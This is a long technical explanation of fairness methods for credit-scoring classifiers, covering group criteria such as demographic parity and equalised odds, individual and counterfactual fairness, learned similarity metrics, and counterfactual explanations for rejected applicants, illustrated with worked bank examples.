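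Two groups can have the same average score but different acceptance rates. Suppose four older applicants score 20, 40, 60 and 80, and four younger ones score 35, 45, 55 and 65. Both groups average 50, so the covariance between age group and score is zero wherever the bank puts its threshold. At a threshold of 50, the bank accepts two people from each group. At 70 it accepts one older person and no younger ones, and at 30 it accepts three older people and all four younger ones.

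Lohaus, Perrot and von Luxburg (2020) prove in *Too Relaxed to Be Fair* that this limitation is general, because adding a constant to everyone's score leaves the covariance unchanged. The reason can be seen in *Spectral Algorithms for Computing Fair Support Vector Machines* (2017), which reaches an equivalent constraint by replacing the yes/no step with straight lines. The threshold then cancels out when the groups are compared.

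A flexible model can also satisfy the covariance limit without changing any decisions. Say the bank accepts eight of ten older applicants and two of ten younger ones, with every accepted person at a distance of +1 and every rejected person at −1. The averages are 0.6 and −0.6. If training moves one of the accepted younger people from +1 to +13, the younger average rises to 0.6 and the covariance vanishes, but the acceptance rates are still 80% and 20%. Lohaus and colleagues found this pattern on 1,000 training records from the Adult dataset, where the task is to predict from US census records who earns more than $50,000. Tightening the covariance limit affected the gap in acceptance rates with simpler models but not with complex ones.

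Zafar and colleagues got better results on two larger datasets, using logistic regression and support vector machines (a related classifier that also separates classes with a boundary). They compared men with women in 45,222 Adult records, and clients aged 25 to 60 with everyone else in 41,188 records of a bank's marketing calls. As they lowered the covariance limit, the ratio of acceptance rates rose, reaching one on the training data when the covariance was zero. They call this link an empirical observation and say it would be difficult to derive because it depends on the classifier and the data.

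Their constraint can make the groups equal in different ways. On the Adult data, it moved some men out of the positive class and some women into it. On the marketing data, it only moved people out, because that reduced accuracy less. Zafar and colleagues worried that a bank would dislike losing likely customers this way, and offered a variant that minimises the covariance while keeping everyone in the better-off group whom the ordinary classifier had accepted. This variant accepts more people from both groups but is less accurate at the same ratio.

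For equalised odds, a later version by the same researchers limits the covariance only among misclassified people (*Through the Data Management Lens*, 2021). This constraint is no longer convex, and Lohaus and colleagues describe the resulting problem as hard to optimise, with no guarantee of finding the best solution.

For their own remedy, Lohaus and colleagues keep a proxy but check it against the classifier's real decisions. They add the signed proxy to the training objective, so that changing its weight moves the classifier from strongly favouring one group to strongly favouring the other. They prove that, under fairly mild conditions, the true gap in acceptance rates changes continuously with the weight. The gap must therefore be zero at some weight, which one can search for.

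### Penalties and adversaries

Bechavod and Ligett use a similar proxy in a penalty. Among people whose true outcome is negative, they penalise the absolute or squared difference between the groups' average distances from the boundary. They do the same among people whose true outcome is positive. The two terms push the groups' false positive rates and true positive rates towards equality. Because the proxy may be inaccurate, they train classifiers with a range of penalty weights and choose among them by their actual error rates.

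Adversarial training uses a second model, the adversary, to detect unfairness. *Through the Data Management Lens* describes how the classifier learns to predict the outcome while the adversary learns to predict the protected attribute from the classifier's output. Training penalises the classifier whenever the adversary succeeds. If the adversary receives only the output, the classifier moves towards demographic parity, because any difference between the groups' outputs would help the adversary. If the adversary also receives the true outcome, the classifier moves towards equalised odds. The approach suits neural networks, which already train by gradients, but an adversary may fail because it is too weak to find a difference that exists.

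### Adjusting thresholds after training

Hardt and colleagues keep the trained score unchanged and choose a threshold for each group. To reach demographic parity, the bank lowers the threshold for younger applicants and raises it for older ones until it accepts the same share of each group. To reach equal opportunity, it adjusts the thresholds until the groups' true positive rates are equal.

Equalised odds is harder because one threshold per group has to match two rates across groups, the false positive rate and the true positive rate. As a group's threshold moves, these two rates trace its ROC curve. By choosing at random between two thresholds, the bank can also reach any point on the straight line between their points on the curve. The points the bank can reach for a group form the convex hull of its curve. *Unprocessing Seven Years of Algorithmic Fairness* (2023) notes that a solution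 for strict equalised odds has to lie where the groups' convex hulls overlap.

Suppose the bank has kept only its original yes/no decisions. Following them gives a false positive rate of 20% and a true positive rate of 80% for older applicants, and 10% and 70% for younger ones. For either group, the bank can also reject everyone, accept everyone, or mix these options at random. The best pair of rates it can achieve for both groups is a false positive rate of 18% and a true positive rate of 73%. To achieve it, the bank randomly refuses one in eleven of the older people it would have accepted, and randomly accepts one in eleven of the younger people it would have refused. Its mistakes rise from 38 to about 45.

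Much of that loss comes from requiring exact equality. The original decisions would have passed with a tolerance of ten points. *Unprocessing Seven Years of Algorithmic Fairness* gives an example in which a tolerance of five points removes the need for randomisation.

Unlike the training methods, this usually requires the bank to know each applicant's protected attribute and to apply openly different rules to different groups. Zafar and colleagues regard that as disparate treatment, the form of discrimination in which a decision depends directly on the attribute. With the covariance constraint or the reductions algorithm, the bank can leave the attribute out of the features, but it still needs the attribute for the training data.

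The other objection is that adjusting a finished classifier may come too late. In an example from Bechavod and Ligett, a yes/no protected attribute matches the true outcome 90% of the time, and an ordinary yes/no feature matches it 80% of the time. The most accurate classifier uses only the protected attribute and has an error of 10%, but it accepts everyone in one group and no one in the other. Its decisions depend only on group membership, so its error rates can be equalised only by deciding at random, which has an error of 50%. Training with a penalty instead produces a classifier that uses the ordinary feature, which has equal error rates in the two groups and an overall error of 20%.

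The example depends on discarding the score. A well-estimated probability would still reflect the ordinary feature. In the group that does better, people with the feature would have a 97% chance of a positive outcome and people without it 69%. In the other group, the figures would be 31% and 3%. A threshold of 80% for the first group and 20% for the second reproduces the fair classifier exactly, so a bank that plans to adjust its decisions later should keep the full score.

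### What the comparisons found

Agarwal and colleagues compared their reductions algorithm with group thresholds and with two methods that alter the training data, on four datasets: Adult, COMPAS, a study of who passes the US bar exam, and the Dutch census. They trained on 75% of each dataset, tested on the rest, and gave every method the protected attribute as a feature. Almost every method removed much of the disparity with little loss of accuracy. The main exception was on the Dutch census, where error rose the most in relative terms. Group thresholds reduced the disparity to a level statistically indistinguishable from zero, but sometimes with a higher error than the reductions algorithm had at the same level of disparity.

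Bechavod and Ligett used 5,278 COMPAS records, with black and white defendants as the groups, and averaged their results over five random splits. The table gives the results for methods designed to equalise both error rates.

| Method | Accuracy | Gap in false positive rate | Gap in true positive rate |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Ordinary logistic regression | 67.2% | 20 points | 30 points |
| Squared penalty | 66.1% | 2 points | 3 points |
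| Covariance among misclassified people | 66.1% | 3 points | 11 points |
| Group thresholds | 64.5% | 1 point | 1 point |

The penalty looks better than thresholds on accuracy but worse on fairness, so these rows do not show which method is preferable. For a comparison at equal gaps, Bechavod and Ligett adjusted their own classifier after training until both gaps were one point, and report an accuracy of 65.9%. This favours combining the two approaches over using thresholds alone. But Bechavod and Ligett took the figures for covariance and thresholds from Zafar and colleagues' earlier paper instead of rerunning those methods, and a difference of 1.4 points between separate experiments on a dataset of this size is weak evidence.

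The loss of accuracy also depends on how large the gaps between groups were under the ordinary classifier. On 30,000 records of Taiwanese credit card users, ordinary logistic regression had gaps between men and women of only one and five points, and the absolute-value penalty cut them to zero and one with no loss of accuracy. On the Adult data, where the gap in true positive rates was 39 points, reducing it to four lowered accuracy from 80.0% to 77.6%.

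More recent work has not found one method that is best overall. Asiaee and Aryan (2026) compared methods on ten random splits of Adult, COMPAS and German Credit, a set of 1,000 loan records, in *Projected Boosting with Fairness Constraints*. The reductions algorithm could reach smaller gaps in acceptance rates than the alternatives, but it lost more accuracy. Reweighting the training data once, so that group and outcome are no longer associated, was often competitive for demographic parity. It is also far simpler because it doesn't require repeated retraining.

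Boubekraoui, d'Aloisio and Di Marco (2026), in *A Generalised Exponentiated Gradient Approach to Enhance Fairness*, extend the reductions algorithm to decisions with more than two outcomes, such as a lender sorting applicants into several price bands, and to several fairness criteria at once. They tested it against six other methods on ten datasets and report fairness improvements of up to 92%, though this is the best case and a poor guide to the typical improvement.

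Jiang and Dobriban (2025), in *Fair Classification by Direct Intervention on Operating Characteristics*, work with thresholds instead. They first find the best combination of error rates that every group can reach, then change as few of the original decisions as possible to reach it. On COMPAS and a US census income dataset, they satisfied demographic parity, equalised odds and predictive parity together, with close to the smallest possible loss of accuracy. They met each criterion only within a tolerance, so the result doesn't contradict the proofs that such criteria conflict.

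### New applicants and small groups

A classifier is most likely to miss its criterion on new cases when a group is small. Agarwal and colleagues prove that the extra violation to expect on new data shrinks roughly with the square root of the number of training examples in the group. With 10,000 older applicants and 100 younger ones, the guarantee is about ten times looser for the younger group. Equalised odds divides the data further. If only 40 of those 100 younger people would repay, the bank has to estimate their true positive rate from those 40. If that rate is 70%, the estimate has a standard error of about seven percentage points.

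When Zafar and colleagues used race as the protected attribute on the Adult data, the category "Other" made up 0.8% of the records, or about 360 people. They could not estimate the covariance accurately for so few people, and the classifier did not reach equal rates for that group.

*When Post-Processing Fairness Constraints Help and When They Harm* (Narla, 2026) tested group thresholds more widely, using the open-source tool Fairlearn in eight evaluations ranging from criminal justice to farm loans. Each evaluation combined a dataset with two or three kinds of classifier, giving 21 pairs in total. For demographic parity, Narla measured the difference in acceptance rates between the most and least favoured groups on test data. Thresholds reduced this gap in 9 of the 14 pairs where it started above 20 percentage points, but increased it in 3 of the 4 where it started below 5. Afterwards, nine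 of the 21 pairs still had gaps above 10 points. Two of the evaluations used the same law school data, so the evidence is somewhat weaker than eight separate datasets would provide.

Four of the five failures among the large gaps came from tiny groups. The COMPAS test set had seven Asian defendants and one Native American. A group of one has a rate of either 0% or 100%, so a single decision can determine the largest gap. With logistic regression, the gap appeared to grow from 55 points to 71. When Narla left out groups with fewer than 30 test records, the gap shrank from 39 points to 19. Leaving them out makes the method look better, but it excludes people in groups too small to tell whether the method worked for them.

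Unlike the others, the fifth failure occurred because Narla had chosen the thresholds on the same records that trained the classifier. A random forest, which combines many decision trees, can fit its training records almost perfectly, so its scores are much more confident for those people than for new ones. On a small set of student records, thresholds chosen this way increased the gap between the sexes from 24 points to 36. Choosing them on records held back from training reduced the gap to less than one point. For the other kinds of classifier, holding records back gave smaller improvements, since it leaves less data for training.

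Narla's results for Lending Club, an American loan company, show why a bank should look at the rates as well as the gap between groups. One classifier predicted default 2.8 times as often for borrowers in the lowest quarter of incomes as for those in the highest. The adjustment brought the ratio to 0.97 by raising the share of predicted defaulters from under 4% to about 40% in every quarter, although only 20% of borrowers defaulted. Part of that rise comes from Narla having Fairlearn choose thresholds for balanced accuracy, which gives defaulters and repayers equal importance however few defaulters there are. Narla did not run the same setting without a fairness constraint, so it is unclear how much of the rise comes from the constraint.

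## Individual fairness and how classifiers are trained for it

Equal rates between groups leave a bank free to treat two nearly identical applicants in opposite ways, which individual fairness rules out.

### The Lipschitz condition

Dwork and colleagues start from a similarity metric, a function d that gives every pair of applicants a distance between 0 and 1. Two people at distance 0 are alike for the purposes of the decision, and two people at distance 1 are as different as the metric allows. The metric belongs to a particular task, so two people may be close as borrowers and far apart as candidates for a nursing job. If M(x) is the probability that the bank accepts person x, the classifier is individually fair when

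|M(x) − M(y)| ≤ d(x, y) for every pair of people x and y.

Mathematicians call this a Lipschitz condition, because it limits how quickly a function's output can change as its input changes. Later papers often write L · d(x, y) on the right, where setting the constant L to 1 gives the original condition and a smaller L makes it stricter.

Suppose two applicants are at distance 0.1. The bank may accept one with probability 0.45 and the other with probability 0.55, because the difference does not exceed the distance. It may not accept one outright and reject the other, because the probabilities would then differ by 1.

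A hard threshold creates this problem wherever people are close together on either side of it. If the bank accepts everyone who scores at least 60, a person at 60 has probability 1 and a person at 59.9 has probability 0, however alike they are. A yes/no rule satisfies the condition only if every accepted person is at distance 1 from every rejected person. Real applicants differ from one another by small steps, so the bank can usually meet this requirement only by accepting everybody or nobody. A more useful rule has to randomise. If each point of score counts as a distance of 0.1, the bank could reject everyone below 55, accept everyone above 65, and raise the chance of acceptance by ten percentage points per point of score in between.

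Two identical applicants may therefore get different answers, as with the reductions algorithm's mixture of classifiers. A rejected person also has good reason to apply again, because three attempts with a 45% chance each give an 83% chance of at least one acceptance. To prevent this, the bank would have to keep the first draw on file.

A limit on differences is also loose when probabilities are small. At distance 0.1, the bank may give one person a 1% chance of acceptance and another an 11% chance. Dwork and colleagues therefore offer a version based on ratios, in which two people's probabilities of acceptance, and of rejection, may differ by a factor of at most e^d. At distance 0.1 that factor is about 1.105, so the second person's chance could be at most about 1.1%.

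Hard thresholds remain a problem when applicants can improve their scores. Zuo and Khalili (2026), in *Individual Fairness In Strategic Classification*, consider people who improve their scores only when acceptance is worth more to them than the effort. If the threshold is 60 and nobody finds it worthwhile to gain more than eight points, an applicant at 52 rises to 60 and gets the loan, while an applicant at 51.9 doesn't try and is rejected. The change from rejection to acceptance now happens at an initial score of 52 instead of 60, and is just as abrupt. Zuo and Khalili prove that, if differences in features always show up in the score, a fixed threshold violates the condition for some pair of people however large L is.

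They remedy this by drawing the threshold at random and capping how much probability can fall on any narrow range of values. If the bank draws it evenly from 50 to 70, one point of score changes the chance of acceptance by at most five percentage points. A linear programme then finds the distribution of thresholds with the fewest errors under the cap. Zuo and Khalili put a similar limit on differences in the cost of adjusting, which the original condition does not cover.

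### The linear programme

Many classifiers can satisfy the same metric, including one that gives everybody the same probability. Dwork and colleagues let the decision-maker choose among them according to its own interests. The bank states what it loses by accepting or rejecting each person, and then solves

minimise the average over x of M(x) · (loss from accepting x) + (1 − M(x)) · (loss from rejecting x),

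subject to |M(x) − M(y)| ≤ d(x, y) for every pair, and 0 ≤ M(x) ≤ 1.

The unknowns are the probabilities M(x), and they appear only multiplied by fixed numbers or subtracted from one another. The problem is therefore a linear programme, which standard software solves efficiently. However, the number of constraints grows quickly because each pair of applicants adds more, and 200 applicants make 19,900 pairs.

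An example with three applicants, P, Q and R, shows how it works. The distance is 0.1 between P and Q, 0.3 between Q and R, and 0.4 between P and R. The bank considers both kinds of mistake equally bad.

| Applicant | Chance of repaying | Acceptance probability without the condition | With the condition |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| P | 90% | 1 | 1 |
| Q | 60% | 1 | 0.9 |
| R | 20% | 0 | 0.6 |

The expected number of mistakes rises from 0.7 to 1.08. R will probably default but still gets a 60% chance of a loan, because lowering P's and Q's chances would add more expected mistakes than raising R's does. If that looks like a bad outcome, the problem is the metric, which places R much closer to P than their chances of repaying justify.

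### When individual fairness brings equal acceptance rates

Whether individual fairness also produces demographic parity depends on how far apart the two groups are on the metric. Dwork and colleagues measure this with the earthmover distance. If each group is pictured as a pile of earth spread over the range of possible applicants, the earthmover distance is the least work needed to reshape one pile into the other, where work is the amount of earth moved times the distance it travels.

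They prove that this distance equals the largest gap in acceptance rates that any individually fair classifier can produce. To see why the gap can't be larger, suppose each younger applicant is matched with an older one. Within a pair, the two acceptance probabilities differ by no more than the distance between the two people, so the groups' acceptance rates differ by no more than the average distance over all the pairs. The matching with the smallest average distance gives the tightest limit. Linear programming theory shows that some individually fair classifier reaches this limit.

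In the earlier example, 60 of 100 older applicants and 40 of 100 younger ones would repay. Suppose the metric puts people with the same outcome at distance 0 and people with different outcomes at distance 1. If each younger applicant is paired with an older one, 80 pairs can share an outcome, but the other 20 must match a younger person who would default with an older person who would repay. The average distance is then 0.2, so an individually fair classifier can have a gap of up to 20 points, the same as the perfect classifier's. If the metric put people with different outcomes only 0.5 apart, the largest possible gap would be 10 points.

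Individual fairness therefore guarantees approximate parity only when the groups lie close together. When they lie far apart, it can leave room for abuse. Dwork and colleagues imagine a lender that shows each person one of two loan advertisements. A protected group makes up 10% of the population. Nine-tenths of its members have low credit scores, and so do the same number of people outside the group. Showing the worse offer to everyone with a low score is individually fair if low scorers are close to one another and far from high scorers. But a hostile lender could replace that offer with an insulting message and drive away 90% of the protected group while losing only 10% of everyone else.

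Requiring parity as well as the fairness condition under the same metric leaves little except treating everybody alike. Dwork and colleagues suggest keeping the condition within each group and relaxing it between groups. Their procedure first matches each protected person with a mixture of people from the other group, keeping the distances short and covering the other group evenly. The linear programme then runs on the other group alone, and each protected person receives the average probability of their matches. The groups' acceptance rates are nearly equal, and similar people within a group still get similar chances. The average violation of the condition between groups is no larger than the average distance between matched people.

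### Counterfactual fairness

A related criterion compares each applicant with a hypothetical version of the same person. Kusner, Loftus and colleagues (2017), in *Counterfactual Fairness*, begin with a causal model, a set of equations stating how the features and the protected attribute influence one another. The equations include background variables, U, for whatever else makes a person's features what they are. A classifier is counterfactually fair if, for every person with features x and attribute a, and every other possible value a′,

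Pr(Ŷ(A←a) = 1 | X = x, A = a) = Pr(Ŷ(A←a′) = 1 | X = x, A = a).

The arrow means we set the attribute to the value shown and use the equations to recompute everything that depends on it. The part after the bar means we first infer the person's background variables from their real record and then hold them fixed.

Suppose that in a bank's causal model, savings equal U for younger people and U plus $4,000 for older people, who have had longer to save. A younger applicant with $3,000 has U = $3,000, and would have had $7,000 if older. A bank that requires $5,000 would reject this applicant but accept the older counterfactual one, so its rule is not counterfactually fair. A rule based on U alone would be counterfactually fair. Kusner and colleagues show that any classifier using only variables that the protected attribute does not influence satisfies the definition.

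The causal equations can affect whether a rule passes a counterfactual test. Benítez-Peña, Kolic and colleagues (2026), in *Trade-offs Between Individual and Group Fairness in Machine Learning*, describe a simpler test that switches the attribute and leaves every other feature alone. Any rule that leaves age out passes this simpler test, including the bank's savings rule.

In terms of the Lipschitz condition, counterfactual fairness puts a person and their counterfactual self at distance 0 and places no limit on other pairs. This removes the need for a full metric, but the bank has to defend the equations it uses to estimate the counterfactual, since nobody can observe what the applicant would have saved as an older person.

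### Guarantees from a sample

The linear programme assigns probabilities to the people in the bank's file and offers no rule for the next applicant. Even a rule that treats everyone on file fairly may fail on new people. Rothblum and Yona (2018), in *Probably Approximately Metric-Fair Learning*, point out that a small subgroup might be missing from the file altogether, in which case a classifier could discriminate against its members without the bank being able to tell. They relax the condition to

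Pr(|M(x) − M(x′)| > d(x, x′) + γ) ≤ α,

where x and x′ are two people drawn at random from the population. With γ = 0.05 and α = 0.01, two people at distance 0.1 may have acceptance probabilities up to 0.15 apart, and one pair in a hundred may exceed its limit.

Rothblum and Yona prove that a classifier meeting this relaxed condition on a large enough sample very nearly meets it in the population. In their bound, the number of records needed grows with the inverse square of the extra error allowed in each of α and γ, so halving both requires sixteen times as many records.

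The exempted pairs can be concentrated on a few people. Among 10,000 applicants, any 50 people appear in about 1% of all pairs, so the bank could treat those 50 differently from everyone similar to them and still pass. Rothblum and Yona acknowledge that their guarantee protects groups well above α in size but not small groups or individuals, which is a serious limitation for a criterion meant to protect individuals.

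As with acceptance rates, training is difficult because the number of pairs over the limit is not a convex function of the classifier's weights. Rothblum and Yona replace this number with the average excess, which is the average amount by which pairs exceed their distance, counting pairs within it as zero. If the average excess is at most α · γ, or 0.0005 in the example, no more than 1% of pairs can be over by more than 0.05. For predictors whose probability is a weighted sum of the features, this limit is convex and the search is fast. The method loses some accuracy, since Rothblum and Yona guarantee only that it competes with classifiers that meet a stricter version of the condition. For logistic predictors, whose probability can rise sharply around a threshold, the running time grows exponentially with the steepness allowed.

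Requiring the exact condition can make an easy task impossible to do efficiently. Rothblum and Yona construct a problem in which a single feature determines the outcome, together with two possible metrics. Under one metric, everybody is at distance 1 from everybody else, so the perfect classifier is fair. Under the other, each person is at distance 0 from someone with the opposite outcome, so every fair classifier is wrong half the time. Cryptographic techniques make the two metrics impossible to tell apart in any reasonable amount of time. A learning algorithm that must never be unfair therefore has to produce a classifier that is fair under either metric, and such a classifier can do little better than guess. The proof rules out an efficient method that works for every metric, but these metrics are contrived, so one may still exist for the metrics a lender would use.

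### Searching for people treated differently

Comparing pairs of real applicants can miss unfairness because the records may not contain a pair that would reveal it. If everyone on file from one district is rich and everyone from another is poor, the bank has no two applicants from those districts who differ only in where they live. An investigator can solve this by making up applicants. Bertrand and Mullainathan answered job advertisements in Boston and Chicago with fictitious CVs, randomly giving each a white-sounding or African-American-sounding name. The CVs with white-sounding names received 50% more callbacks.

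Yurochkin, Bower and Sun (2019), in *Training individually fair ML models with Sensitive Subspace Robustness*, build this kind of search into training, in a method called SenSR. Their metric ignores certain "sensitive" directions, meaning combinations of features that an expert has named, or an algorithm has found, as carrying information about the protected attribute. For each applicant x with outcome y, SenSR looks for the altered profile x* that maximises

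loss(x*, y) − λ · d(x, x*)².

For each real applicant, SenSR searches for the profile on which the classifier does worst, after subtracting a penalty for distance from that applicant. It adjusts the penalty's weight, λ, to keep the average distance within a set limit, then trains the classifier on the altered profiles with the original outcomes. Suppose an applicant who would repay has a 70% chance of acceptance, but only a 40% chance once the search changes her district. If the metric ignores districts, this change incurs no penalty, so SenSR trains on the altered profile and pushes the 40% up.

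SenSR can overlook a difference that runs the other way. Take an applicant who would default but has a 90% chance of acceptance, which falls to 50% in another district. The classifier is less wrong about the altered profile, so a search for higher loss passes it by. Yurochkin and Sun (2020), in *SenSeI*, search instead for the profile whose output differs most from the original, whichever way it differs. They add the difference to the training objective as a penalty:

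minimise error(M) + ρ · R(M),

where R(M) is the largest average difference in output that anyone could produce by moving profiles an average distance of at most ε. The weight ρ lets the bank set the price of unfairness separately from accuracy. In SenSR the two are tied together, because it judges every altered profile against the original applicant's outcome.

The penalty R is an average, so some people can still be treated unfairly when it is low. Yurochkin and Sun prove that if R is 0.02, at most 10% of people can have an acceptance probability that differs by 0.2 or more from that of a comparable profile, meaning one within distance ε. They report that their method is fairer than several other training methods at classifying incomes, predicting occupations and detecting toxic comments.

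Zhao and Ng (2026), in *Individual Fairness via Local Predictive Consistency*, think that even comparing only nearby pairs can be too strict a test, because a few awkward pairs may force large changes on the whole classifier. They compare each person's prediction with a weighted average of the predictions for similar people, and penalise the squared difference. This gives each person a score, which helps a bank find applicants it may be treating inconsistently. But the average can hide disagreement between neighbours. A person with a prediction of 0.5 and two equally close neighbours at 0.2 and 0.8 gets a perfect score, although each neighbour is 0.3 away. An applicant with no similar people on file also gets a perfect score, so Zhao and Ng report separately how many people have real neighbours.

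### Learning the metric from human judgements

All of these methods need someone to supply the metric, and more loan records do not make up for a bad one. The guarantee for SenSR includes a term for the error in the metric, and that term shrinks only if the metric improves.

Researchers often choose a distance measure for convenience. Pérez-Peralta, Benítez-Peña and Lillo (2026), in *On the use of graph models to achieve individual and group fairness*, say that the choice requires deep knowledge of the case, and then use the straight-line distance between people's features "for simplicity". This is reasonable for their aim of comparing algorithms under the same conditions, but a lender that did the same would count irrelevant features, and features that reveal group membership, as differences between people.

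The scale of the distance also affects measured fairness. In *Is Fairness Truly Fair?*, Ding, Zang and colleagues (2026) studied models that perform several tasks at once. Auditors often derive the permitted difference in these models' predictions from each model's own internal distances, so a model that spreads its internal representations further apart gets a looser limit and appears fairer without treating people more alike. Ding and colleagues instead set one limit in advance for all the models they compare.

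A more principled approach is to ask people. Few of us could say whether two loan applicants are 0.2 or 0.3 apart, but we might be able to say which of two applicants is more like a third. *Operationalizing Individual Fairness via Gradient Descent and Bradley-Terry Models* (Olson, Deng and colleagues, 2026) learns a metric from such answers. It assumes the metric is a Mahalanobis distance, so learning it means finding a set of weights. In its simplest form, this distance multiplies each squared difference between two people's features by a weight, adds up the results and takes the square root. The full version also weights combinations of features.

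Judges make mistakes, especially when the choice is close. Olson and colleagues describe this with the Bradley-Terry model, a standard model of comparisons between pairs. The probability that a judge says person i is more like j than like k is

exp(d²(i, k)) / (exp(d²(i, j)) + exp(d²(i, k))).

If the squared distances to j and k are 1 and 2, the judge correctly picks j about 73% of the time. If they are 1 and 4, the judge does so about 95% of the time. The algorithm first makes a rough estimate of all the distances from the pattern of answers, because the next step could otherwise settle on a poor solution. It then adjusts the weights step by step to make the observed answers as likely as possible. Olson and colleagues prove that, under their assumptions, the learned weights approach the true ones as the number of people grows. An earlier method by Ilvento also used such comparisons, but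 it required them to be free of mistakes and needed some numerical distances as well.

The experiments used simulated answers instead of human judges. For each dataset, Olson and colleagues generated a "true" metric at random, simulated answers from it, learned a metric from those answers, and used SenSeI to train a neural network to be fair under the learned metric. They then checked the network against both metrics. Their main measure is a ratio comparing the classifier's error on a similar but worse-treated profile with its error on the original person. A value near 1 indicates fairness. On the five main datasets, which included employment, credit card default and diabetes records, the ratio under the learned metric differed from the ratio under the true one by 0.14% to 0.60%.

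This is weaker support than it sounds, because all of those ratios were within 1% of 1 and had little room to differ. On another dataset, about crime in American communities, the classifier was noticeably less fair, with a ratio of 1.11 under the learned metric and 1.18 under the true one, so the learned metric understated the unfairness.

Olson and colleagues also measured fairness in the original sense, by finding the pair of people whose outputs differed most relative to the distance between them. The results under the two metrics differed by 1.25% to 160%. The largest gap was on the credit card data, where the worst pair had a ratio of 0.95 under the true metric and 2.47 under the learned one. With L set to 1, the same classifier would pass under the true metric and fail under the learned one. Olson and colleagues explain that a maximum over all pairs is unstable because a tiny error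 in a short distance can greatly change the ratio. That is a fair point about measurement, but the original condition applies to every pair.

The number of questions is another obstacle. The simulated datasets had 120 people each, and the experiment included each possible comparison with probability one half, which comes to about 840,000 answers. At five seconds each, they would take nearly 1,200 hours. Fewer answers might be enough, particularly if someone chose the questions carefully, but these experiments did not test that.

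### The moral judgement inside the metric

Suppose a younger applicant has $3,000 in savings and an older one has $7,000. One metric puts them far apart because the older applicant has more to fall back on. Another puts them close together because each has saved about as much as expected for their age. The linear programme will enforce either metric equally well, and the bank's decisions will be "individually fair" both times. Dwork and colleagues called justifying the metric one of the most challenging parts of their approach. They wanted the metric to be public, open to debate and typically set by someone other than the lender, such as a regulator.

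Fleisher (2021), in *What's Fair about Individual Fairness?*, argues that to build the similarity metric, we must already have decided which differences between people may fairly affect the outcome. Individual fairness can therefore help us apply that judgement consistently, but it cannot define fairness. Fleisher also argues that similar treatment is not enough for fairness, since a decision-maker can treat everybody similarly and badly. For example, a bank that rejects all applicants on a whim satisfies individual fairness under any similarity metric.

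The objection still applies when the metric is learned from human judges. Fleisher warns that judges may pass on their implicit biases. If they tend to see younger applicants as unreliable, the metric will place younger and older people with identical finances far apart, and the classifier may then treat them differently. Fleisher also doubts that a single number can always capture similarity, because some of the values involved have no common scale. It is unclear, for example, how many months of missed payments are equivalent to a year spent caring for a sick parent. The Bradley-Terry model treats disagreement among judges as random error around one true metric. If the judges hold different moral views, the algorithm may learn a compromise that none of them would defend.

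These arguments are convincing against individual fairness as a definition of fairness, but less so against its use as a tool. Equalised odds also depends on a prior judgement that the recorded outcome is the right measure of who deserves a loan, and a published similarity metric at least lets people see and dispute the judgement behind it. The problem of incommensurable values is harder to answer, and may rule out the method for decisions that involve many kinds of merit.

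The dispute over whether individual and group fairness conflict also centres on the metric. Benítez-Peña and colleagues present the usual view that they often do. If two groups have different distributions of scores, the bank can equalise acceptance rates only by treating some people with the same score differently. It might set a threshold of 60 for older applicants and 50 for younger ones, so that of two applicants who score 55, only the younger gets a loan. If the metric is based on scores alone, these two applicants are at distance 0, and giving them opposite decisions breaks the condition as badly as possible.

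Binns (2020), in *On the Apparent Conflict Between Individual and Group Fairness*, replies that the principles behind the two criteria are compatible. Someone who thinks younger people score lower because of unfair disadvantages has a reason to want equal acceptance rates. For the same reason, they would reject a metric based on raw scores and regard a younger person who scores 55 as similar to an older person who scores 65. Someone who thinks the scores reflect choices for which people are responsible has no reason to want either change. On Binns's account, the conflict appears when we take the group criterion from one moral view and the metric from the other.

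Dwork and colleagues had already described a mathematical counterpart to this reply. They look for a new metric that stays as close as possible to the old one while bringing the groups within a small earthmover distance of each other. Individual fairness under the new metric then implies approximate demographic parity.

Binns's argument succeeds in principle, but a bank whose regulator has fixed both the metric and the acceptance rates still faces the conflict in practice. The argument also creates a problem for defenders of individual fairness, because if we may adjust the metric until it agrees with our view of what the groups are owed, individual fairness is no longer an independent check on that view.

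## Recourse: what a rejected person would have to change

Research on recourse uses a distance, as individual fairness does, but measures it between a rejected applicant and a changed version of the same person whom the bank would accept, rather than between two applicants.

### The nearest accepted profile

Suppose a bank scores applicants with the formula

score = 0.4 × income + 0.3 × years in job − 0.5 × missed payments,

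where income is in tens of thousands of dollars, and accepts anyone who scores at least 2.0. An applicant who earns $40,000, has held the same job for two years and has missed two payments scores 1.6 + 0.6 − 1.0 = 1.2. The bank refuses the loan because the applicant is 0.8 short. Another $20,000 of income would make up the difference, and so would about 2.7 more years in the job.

"If you had earned $20,000 more, we would have approved the loan" is a counterfactual explanation. Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell (2017), in *Counterfactual Explanations without Opening the Black Box*, proposed giving people statements of this kind, which name other values for some features and the result they would have produced. Ideally the statement changes as little as possible, which means solving

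minimise d(x, x′) subject to h(x′) = 1,

where x is the rejected person's features, x′ is an altered profile, h is the classifier and d is a distance.

The search resembles training in reverse, because the weights stay fixed and the features move. Wachter and colleagues minimise

λ · (f(x′) − y′)² + d(x, x′),

where f(x′) is the altered profile's score and y′ is the target, and raise λ until the score comes close enough to the target. The method works on large neural networks, and the applicant doesn't need to understand how the network reached its answer.

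Finding the nearest accepted profile takes no search when the score is a weighted sum of features. Gupta and colleagues use the standard formula for the distance from a point to a flat boundary, which divides the shortfall by the square root of the sum of the squared weights. For this applicant it gives 0.8 / √(0.4² + 0.3² + 0.5²), or about 1.13. The nearest accepted profile has an income of $46,400, 2.48 years in the job and 1.2 missed payments. This is no use as advice, because nobody can miss 1.2 payments and the applicant can't undo a payment already missed.

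### How the distance changes the answer

The distance of 1.13 depends on the units. If the bank records income in thousands of dollars and cuts the weight on income to 0.04, every decision stays the same, but the distance becomes 1.37. The nearest accepted profile then has only $94 more income, and nearly all of the change is in the other two features.

Wachter and colleagues therefore divide the change in each feature by its median absolute deviation, a measure of how much the feature typically varies between people, and add up the results. Adding absolute changes instead of squared ones also tends to leave most features unchanged, which makes the explanation shorter.

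In one example, a small neural network predicted law students' first-year grades from race, earlier grades and entrance exam score. One black student had a grade-point average of 3.3, an exam score of 28 and a below-average prediction. To reach an average prediction under plain squared distance, the student would have had to be white, with a grade-point average of 5.3 and an exam score of 28.9. Grade-point averages vary over a narrow range, so even an impossible rise counted as a small change. When the distance was rescaled to account for this, the grade-point average stayed at 3.3 and the exam score rose to 33.5, but the student still had to be white.

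That last result shows that the network's output for this student depended on race. A counterfactual that leaves race unchanged would not show that race had no effect, because a smaller change to another variable may have been enough to reach the same output.

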